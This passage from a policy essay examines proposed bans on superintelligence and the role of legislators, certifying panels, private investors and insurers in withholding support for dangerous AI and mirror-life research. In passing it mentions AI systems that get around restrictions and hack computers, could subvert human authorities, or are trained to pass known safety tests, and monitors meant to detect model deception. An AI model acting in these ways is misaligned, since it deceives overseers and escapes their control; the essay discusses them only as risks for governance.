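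Outside reviewers might accept a good safety case for the next model, or at least for training it in isolation. But no type of safety argument for superintelligence is currently well supported.

### Definitions that catch today's models

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, argues that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. The bill prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in a September press release that current models can do both.

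This is a strong objection, and the evidence for it has grown. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research is debatable, but Schlangen points out that the word "automate" has no such qualification. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

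Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. A supporter could also accept Schlangen's reading and reply that Congress should prohibit models that hack into companies. That position is consistent, but it makes the bill a recall of existing products rather than a precaution against future ones, and legislators should understand this before they vote.

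ControlAI's draft handles this better. It penalises attempts to improve dangerous skills, so a company could keep a model that already has them but could not deliberately make the next one better at breaking into computers. However, training a model to program better will usually make it better at hacking too. The draft also requires ministers to regulate such related abilities, which could cover much of what AI companies do.

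A limit on computing power is easier to check than any list of abilities, but it goes out of date. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today while staying below the bill's limit of 10^25 in a little over two years. The limit would also cover many models that hardly anyone considers capable of causing a catastrophe.

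An overly broad definition does less damage under a consensus standard than under a permanent ban. If the rule accidentally covers a harmless model, experts can agree that it is safe and the company can go ahead, provided someone can organise the review quickly. Under S. 5493, the company would have to persuade Congress to change the law. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" on only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract Republicans. The current bill uses that term once and never defines it, so the drafters of a shorter bill would have to write the definition, the hardest part, from scratch.

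### Permanent bans and impossible conditions

A permanent ban on superintelligence assumes that nobody will ever learn how to build it safely, or that it would be undesirable even then. Some people hold the second view, such as the actor Stephen Fry, who signed the Statement and thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could "neither understand nor control". But someone who opposes it only because it is unsafe today has no reason to forbid it permanently, and a ban that can't be lifted in response to new evidence gives researchers less incentive to produce any.

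Supporters of a permanent ban can answer that a later Congress could repeal it. They may also distrust a conditional ban, since companies would spend heavily to have the conditions declared met. These are fair points, and they make the practical difference between the two bans smaller. But lifting a permanent ban would require a majority of legislators to vote for superintelligence, whereas under the Statement legislators could decide now and leave the later judgement to scientists and the public.

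ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by the damage a system can do to national security, so it would not prohibit a very intelligent system that could not subvert human authorities. The prohibition may therefore be less permanent than it looks, since a developer who proved that a system could not do this would not need a repeal. But the developer would first have to build the system without committing a crime, and almost every way of building it involves steps the draft prohibits.

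A different weakness of the Statement's condition is that nobody may ever meet it. Scientists could fail to agree because superintelligence can't be made safe, in which case the prohibition would be working as intended. They could also fail to agree because the threshold is undefined, because companies won't share their models, or because a few people would reject any evidence. Legislators can address the last three causes. They could publish a maximum acceptable risk, pay for the safety research, and require the panel to explain every refusal by naming the evidence it still lacks. A compulsory review every two years or so would also force someone to defend the prohibition in public. None of this guarantees that anyone will find a way to make superintelligence safe, and a pessimist like Roman Yampolskiy presumably expects that there isn't one.

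The pause in the American bill could end too early or last too long, because it depends on staffing a department, which has little to do with safety. A president who disliked the pause could end it by quickly filling the posts and approving weak rules, while one who wanted to stop AI altogether could prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

### The benefits people would lose

The Statement's supporters say people can have most of the benefits of AI without superintelligence. They want "controllable AI tools" for specific problems in health, energy and education. If such tools can deliver most of what people want from AI, a prohibition gives up little, and the case for it comes close to meeting Gardiner's condition that people should care little about the gains they forgo.

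But the distinction between tools and general systems is becoming hard to maintain. Researchers increasingly use the same general-purpose models for biology, mathematics and programming, and a pause at 10^25 operations would stop new versions of those models. Prohibiting only superintelligence would give up much less in the near term. It might still delay or prevent the cures that Bostrom expects from superintelligence, since specialised tools would find them more slowly or not at all.

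Under ControlAI's draft, defendants could not excuse themselves in court by showing that they intended "to produce benefits of any kind". The consensus standard also does not account for benefits, so legislators can consider them only when they write the rule and choose which systems it covers and how much risk counts as safe.

### Rivals who do not stop

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. According to Casar, some people in the technology industry also oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If one country stops and another continues, the first may face the same danger and lose influence over how the technology develops.

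A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, replies that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. It proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home first and then assemble a coalition. This reply is persuasive if governments believe that superintelligence is uncontrollable. A government that sees a 90 percent chance of controlling it may consider it valuable and fear that a rival will get it first.

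Suppose two countries are each building superintelligence, and each project has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe and *D* the loss from letting the rival have superintelligence alone. If both build, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^2. If one stops, the chance falls to *p*, but that country loses *D* if its rival succeeds without a catastrophe. Stopping alone is better if *D* is less than *pL*. With a 10 percent chance per project, a country should stop unilaterally if it thinks letting its rival have superintelligence alone would be less than a tenth as bad as a catastrophe.

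Many people would say that about extinction, but many officials would not. The calculation also overstates the benefit of a unilateral halt, because the two projects are unlikely to be independent. If both use the same methods, they will tend to fail together, so the country that stops removes very little danger. But if the leader stops, a frightened rival might slow down too, or have fewer discoveries to copy.

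A halt by Britain alone would have less effect, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The campaigners seem to accept this. ControlAI's draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on it at least once every six months. Sobel wants Britain to use its 2027 chairmanship of the G20 group of large economies to pursue a ban, and the Welsh MP Ben Lake also called for both domestic restrictions and an international agreement in the Commons in October (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

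Countries are still far from agreeing on such a rule. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

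Governments may be able to agree sooner on something weaker than a consensus standard. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspections would be useful even to governments that never adopt a prohibition, and without them no country could tell whether another was complying with one.

### Who certifies the consensus

Whoever decides whether scientists agree would control permission to build frontier AI, which would be extremely valuable. Companies, their rivals, campaigners and governments would all try to influence the choice of experts. An established company might welcome a demanding process that smaller competitors could not afford.

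The American bill would give the power to a department whose head, like other cabinet members, could be dismissed by the president at any time. ControlAI's draft would give most of it to the Home Secretary, who could add new dangerous skills to the list with Parliament's approval, and could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) recommends a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. Sobel chairs that committee, so he has supported both arrangements within a week.

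The draft contains one useful check on the government. Before imposing precautions on developers, ministers would have to give Parliament a written assessment, something like a safety case for the regulations, explaining how harm could occur, how each precaution would help, and why the precautions go no further than necessary. They would have to review the assessment at least every six months.

Its rules on inspection would make scientific consensus harder to reach, though. Inspectors could test a company's models without letting the company see the tests, and ministers could publish only general conclusions. The secrecy makes sense because a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them. But independent scientists would not see the results either, so they would have to trust the government's conclusions.

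A certifying panel would therefore need secure access to the models and test results, and its members would need protection from the companies and the government. Legislators could draw most members by lot from related fields, for fixed terms. The panel would publish its votes and reasons, except for details that would help someone misuse a model. It should judge only whether the evidence shows that the risk is within the limit. Elected representatives, or the public in a referendum, could then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. This division fits the Statement, which asks for public buy-in separately from scientific consensus.

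## Should private funders apply the standard themselves?

Funders can apply the consensus standard without a law by refusing to finance the construction of a technology until experts agree that the technology is safe. This matters most for frontier AI, which companies build mainly with private money. But private investors have unusually weak reasons to refuse, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

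### Who gains and who loses

A shareholder in a limited company can lose no more than the price of the shares, however much harm the company does. This rule, called limited liability, lets people put savings into businesses they don't run. It also creates an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who choose an activity and profit from it.

Suppose an investor puts 1 into a project that has a 95 percent chance of returning 3. Otherwise, the investor gets nothing back and other people suffer a harm of 10,000. The investor's expected gain is 0.95 × 3 − 1 = 1.85, while the expected harm to everyone else is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500. The investor would expect a profit even if the chance of catastrophe were 66 percent, because 0.34 × 3 is still slightly more than 1. An investor who had to pay for all the harm would refuse if that chance were above about one in 5,000.

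Victims could sue the company, but they could recover no more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if its assets could not cover the damage it might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this problem among the main reasons that firms take too little care.

Investors would suffer in a catastrophe too, but someone who supplies a thousandth of the money would barely reduce the danger by declining to invest, and would give up any profit.

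The example leaves out the benefits to other people, which can be large. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations. If the investor's profit of 2 is 2 percent of the total, success gives everyone else 98, or about 93 after allowing for the 5 percent chance of failure. That is still much less than 500. But if the chance of catastrophe were below about 1 percent, other people would gain on average, and investors might invest too little rather than too much. So the externality justifies extra caution only when the danger is large compared with the benefits to other people.

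### Public grants and private capital

Governments attach conditions to research grants, but scientists with private funding can avoid them. The American halt on gain-of-function research, for example, applied only to federal money. A 2025 executive order called for better oversight of research without federal funding, according to *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

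Some private funders have volunteered for similar rules. Signatories of NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) promise to review a project's safety and security before funding it, and to check afterwards whether the researchers followed good practice. This resembles a licence more than a consensus standard, since each funder decides for itself what is safe enough.

### The pledges on mirror life

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 asked funders to "make clear that they will not support such work", in a passage quoted by GMWatch. In June 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* (2025) reported that no major international non-governmental funder had adopted a policy on mirror biology. Its list of funders to watch included the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation and several large drug companies.

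That November, Renaissance Philanthropy, an American organisation that advises donors and runs science programmes, published *Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms*. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies have also announced that they will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

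Ireland reports that some American funders refuse to support research aimed at creating mirror life, while others also want the synthetic biology they fund to avoid enabling it. The broader pledge covers more of the danger but is harder to apply, because almost any advance in building cells might help someone create mirror life. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh quotes the biotechnologist Andy Ellington asking whether people should have stopped the transistor because it would eventually lead to social media. A funder that refused everything that might contribute to mirror life would also have to judge early research by its distant consequences.

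Public agencies had provided much of the early money for mirror biology, through the American grants and through Chinese, German and European programmes. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, has only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. The president of the European Research Council, Maria Leptin, co-chairs the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, but in a personal capacity, so her role does not commit the council's money.

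These gaps matter because a mirror-life project needs only one rich backer. Scientists expect mirror bacteria to take ten years or more, but Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, suggest that $500 million to $1 billion might shorten that time. They want as many funders as possible, especially the largest, to refuse to support the work, so that researchers cannot go elsewhere for money. The unilateralist's curse applies to funders as well as laboratories. Suppose twenty funders could each afford the project and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent.

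Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that funders and academic publishers are "the real levers of scientific careers". Together they could make mirror life unattractive to scientists who want a normal career. But she said this would stop only "legitimate progress". She recalled that many papers appeared as soon as the gain-of-function pause ended, as if the work had continued in the background.

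### Geoengineering and AI

Private investors have been less cautious about cooling the planet. Make Sunsets, the start-up whose balloons led Mexico to announce a ban, raised several hundred thousand dollars from venture capitalists and sells "cooling credits" to the public. In October 2025, another start-up, Stardust, announced that it had raised $60 million to develop reflective particles and the equipment to spread them. Stardust expects governments to be its customers and says it will not act without their approval. But its investors will profit only if somebody buys the technology, so they have a reason to want it judged safe.

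The sums in AI are far larger. In February 2026 alone, Anthropic raised $30 billion, thirty times the highest estimate of the cost of speeding up mirror life, and OpenAI announced $110 billion in investments from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Early that year, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned about $500 billion in combined capital spending for 2026, much of it on AI data centres.

This concentration of money could make a refusal more powerful in AI than in biology. Very few organisations can invest $30 billion, so a project of that size might stall if a handful of them declined. But those organisations have other reasons to invest. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, and Amazon rents computers to them. Alphabet can pay for Google DeepMind's work from its advertising profits, so it could continue even if every outside investor refused to give it new money.

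### Making it an offence to pay

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make this decision for investors. Reason points out that the bill's prohibition on systems with precursor traits also covers anyone who funds them, although Sanders and Casar describe their ban in terms of people who "develop or deploy" superintelligence. An investor could violate the prohibition through recklessness, without intending to.

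In criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know about a serious risk and ignore it. An investor who had never heard of the precursor traits would probably have a defence. A venture capitalist might not have one if they knew that the sponsors had described two of these traits in current models and still paid to train the next model. The clause would therefore give investors a strong reason to ask what a company is building, though some might avoid asking in order to keep their defence.

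The word "fund" could also cover very different people. Buying newly issued shares gives the company money to spend, while buying existing shares on the stock market pays the previous owner instead of the company. A saver whose pension fund tracks the whole market may own a little of every large AI developer without having chosen any of them. A workable clause would cover buyers of newly issued shares and probably exempt such savers.

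Lawmakers had to draw similar lines when they restricted investment in cluster munitions. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In 2007, Belgium became the first country to ban investment in companies that make them. About a dozen countries now have such laws, including Ireland, New Zealand and the Netherlands. The Belgian and Dutch rules exempt many funds that track a stock-market index.

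It is hard to tell how much these bans achieved. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster munitions in 2016 after years of pressure from campaigners and investors. But the company blamed falling orders and the difficulty of getting government approval for exports, so the investment bans were at most part of the reason. The bans also didn't remove existing weapons, and the United States sent cluster shells from its stocks to Ukraine in 2023.

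Legislators could also define a cluster bomb fairly precisely, and investors could find out who made them. But money for frontier AI usually pays for general-purpose models and data centres, and perhaps nobody will know in advance which training run will produce a forbidden ability. An investment ban would be easier to obey if it applied to particular training runs that a regulator had refused to approve.

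### The case for abstaining

Some people would refuse to finance frontier AI even if their refusal changed nothing. They think it is wrong to pay for a project that risks other people's lives, just as it is wrong to drive the getaway car for a robbery even if another driver is available. This argument from complicity assumes that building the technology is wrong. An investor who thinks the danger is tiny, or that the benefits to existing people justify it, as Bostrom's models sometimes imply, will not accept that premise.

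When a well-informed investor turns down a profitable deal because the developer has no adequate safety case, other investors can also learn that someone with money at stake found the evidence unconvincing. The signal is much weaker when the funder gives up little or nothing by refusing. A foundation that never invests in technology companies loses nothing by promising to avoid AI, and the philanthropies that renounced mirror life gave up very little.

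The remaining argument is that less money means slower progress and more time for safety research. A single investor usually has a tiny effect. Suppose a fund withholds $100 million and other investors replace 95 percent of it, so AI companies lose $5 million. If progress were proportional to spending, and the industry spent $500 billion a year, the refusal would delay AI by about five minutes. Even if nobody replaced the money, the delay would be less than two hours.

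A coalition of the largest investors could achieve far more than one investor acting alone. If investors supplying half of the money withdrew and nobody replaced them, progress might slow a lot, though probably by less than half, since companies would cut their least useful projects first. The extra time would be valuable only if safety research continued, so the coalition would do better to redirect some of the money to that research than to withhold it all.

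### What a seat at the table achieved

The usual argument against abstaining is that someone else will supply the money, and that careful investors can do more good from inside a company. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later paid for Kevin Esvelt's research on mirror life, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

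Open Philanthropy's grant was harder to replace than the $1 billion in pledges OpenAI announced in 2015 would suggest. OpenAI said in 2024 that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant was roughly a fifth of its donations. Without it, OpenAI might have grown more slowly in its early years or turned to commercial investors before Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019.

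Open Philanthropy's influence over OpenAI proved fragile. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Toner then left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they couldn't make the dismissal last when the staff and a much larger investor opposed it.

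Karnofsky may have improved decisions that outsiders never heard about, so we can't conclude from the episode that the grant achieved nothing. But OpenAI adopted safety cases and paused some of its training in 2026, five years after he left, so it is hard to give the grant much credit for either.

Anthropic is a better test, because its founders left OpenAI to build a more safety-minded company, and its early investors shared that aim. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round, of $124 million, in 2021. In 2022, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who also said he was worried about AI, provided most of a $580 million round.

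Some of what followed supports the investors. Anthropic has published a lot of safety research. In 2023 it adopted a policy of matching its safeguards to its models' dangerous abilities, and other leading companies later adopted similar policies. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can also choose a majority of its directors, which limits shareholders' control.

But Anthropic also became one of the strongest competitors in the race its founders had feared. Tallinn said in 2023 that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that founding another AI company had also spread the technology. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that stopping would not help if its competitors continued. By that autumn, its chief executive was calling for slower progress,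 and many of its employees doubted that its strongest models could be released safely.

Early investors may lose their influence. If an investor owns 20 percent of a company and new investors get 15 percent of it in each of five later funding rounds, the first investor's holding falls to 20 × 0.85^5, or about 9 percent. Shares can also pass to people with different aims. After Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed, its administrators sold its stake in Anthropic to pay creditors, and the largest buyer was a company linked to an Abu Dhabi state investment fund.

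These two cases suggest that safety-minded funders can influence a young company's research and rules but rarely gain the power to stop the company later. Someone who invests to gain influence should therefore obtain specific rights at the start, such as a veto over training without an approved safety case. An investor who receives only a board seat and a promise of consultation has little reason to expect more than Open Philanthropy got.

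### Paying for safety research

A funder that refuses to pay for building a dangerous technology can still pay for research that might eventually justify building it. Before the Sloan Foundation joined the pledge on mirror life, its *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* (2024) grant provided $30,000 for scientists to discuss the threat. Ireland reports that Paul-Enguerrand Fady's organisation has drawn up a list of safety experiments, backed by grants, that would not bring anyone closer to making a mirror organism.

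Some research both advances a technology and helps make it safer. A $400,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation to a team at the University of New Mexico is meant both to improve tools for making proteins outside living cells and to help scientists understand the danger of mirror life. Similarly, AI researchers who worried about safety helped develop the technique of training models on people's judgements of their answers. This made the models easier to direct and made chatbots much better products.

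A funder could ask whether a project would help someone build the dangerous system even if everybody ignored its findings about safety. Testing whether a company's monitors detect deception usually would not, but making a model better at long tasks so that researchers can study it would. Projects in between might still deserve support if their results went to outside reviewers first.

Safety funders have much less money than builders. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has donated more than $400 million for work on AI and biosecurity, according to Zadeh. That is a little over 1 percent of what Anthropic raised in February 2026.

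### Money in stages

Investors can also pay in instalments and release each one only when the developer meets a condition. For example, an investor in an AI company could pay for the next training run only after outside specialists had accepted the safety case for it. NTI's *Mirror Life Threats* proposes something similar for biology. Every grant proposal would include a structured risk assessment, and funders would work together to restrict money for high-risk mirror biology.

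Large investors already impose conditions, but usually for commercial reasons. In 2025, SoftBank led a planned $40 billion investment in OpenAI that could fall to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The deal shows that an investor can get even a leading AI company to promise major changes in return for money, though SoftBank's condition was unrelated to safety.

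Competition between investors makes this difficult, because a company with several offers will tend to choose the one with the fewest conditions. A safety condition therefore works best when the largest investors all insist on it. They might agree to this more readily than to a boycott, because they could still make money. However, competition authorities might object to such an agreement, so it would be legally safer for a regulator to set the condition for everyone.

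### Insurers as a check

Requiring insurance is another way to make builders and investors consider the harm to others. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse cover if the danger is too great. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, calls this "regulation by insurance". But insurance also creates moral hazard, because people take less care when someone else will pay for their mistakes. It reduces harm only if the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect. Critics have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

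In the earlier example, if the insurer charged a fair premium, equal to the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the maximum payout, full cover would cost 500 and no one would invest. Partial cover might also stop the project, depending on the chance of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Investor's expected gain without insurance | Expected harm to others | Cover that would remove the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
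| 5% | 1.85 | 500 | 37, or 0.4% of the harm |
| 1% | 1.97 | 100 | 197, or 2% |
| 0.1% | 2.00 | 10 | 1,997, or 20% |
| 0.01% | 2.00 | 1 | More than the whole harm |

When the danger is high, even a policy that covers a tiny part of the harm would deter investors. At 0.1 percent, the expected harm is still five times the investor's gain, but a policy would have to cover a fifth of the damage to stop the project, and no insurer could pay that much if civilisation collapsed. In the last row, the investor's gain exceeds the expected harm, so insurance would not stop the project, although a consensus standard might still forbid it.

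Another weakness of insurers is that they too have limited liability. An insurer with $10 billion in assets loses the same amount in a $20 billion disaster as in one that ends civilisation, so it has no financial reason to charge extra for the second. After an extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for runaway AI.

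Nuclear power shows the limits of ordinary insurance. American reactor owners must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. That is less than a tenth of the Japanese government's 2016 estimate of the cost of the Fukushima disaster, which came nowhere near threatening civilisation.

Trout does not expect AI companies to buy suitable insurance voluntarily. He would prefer a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so they would all have a reason to inspect one another. The law would bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Such a mutual might prevent accidents that cost billions, including some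 that could grow into worse ones, but its members would share the industry's optimism.
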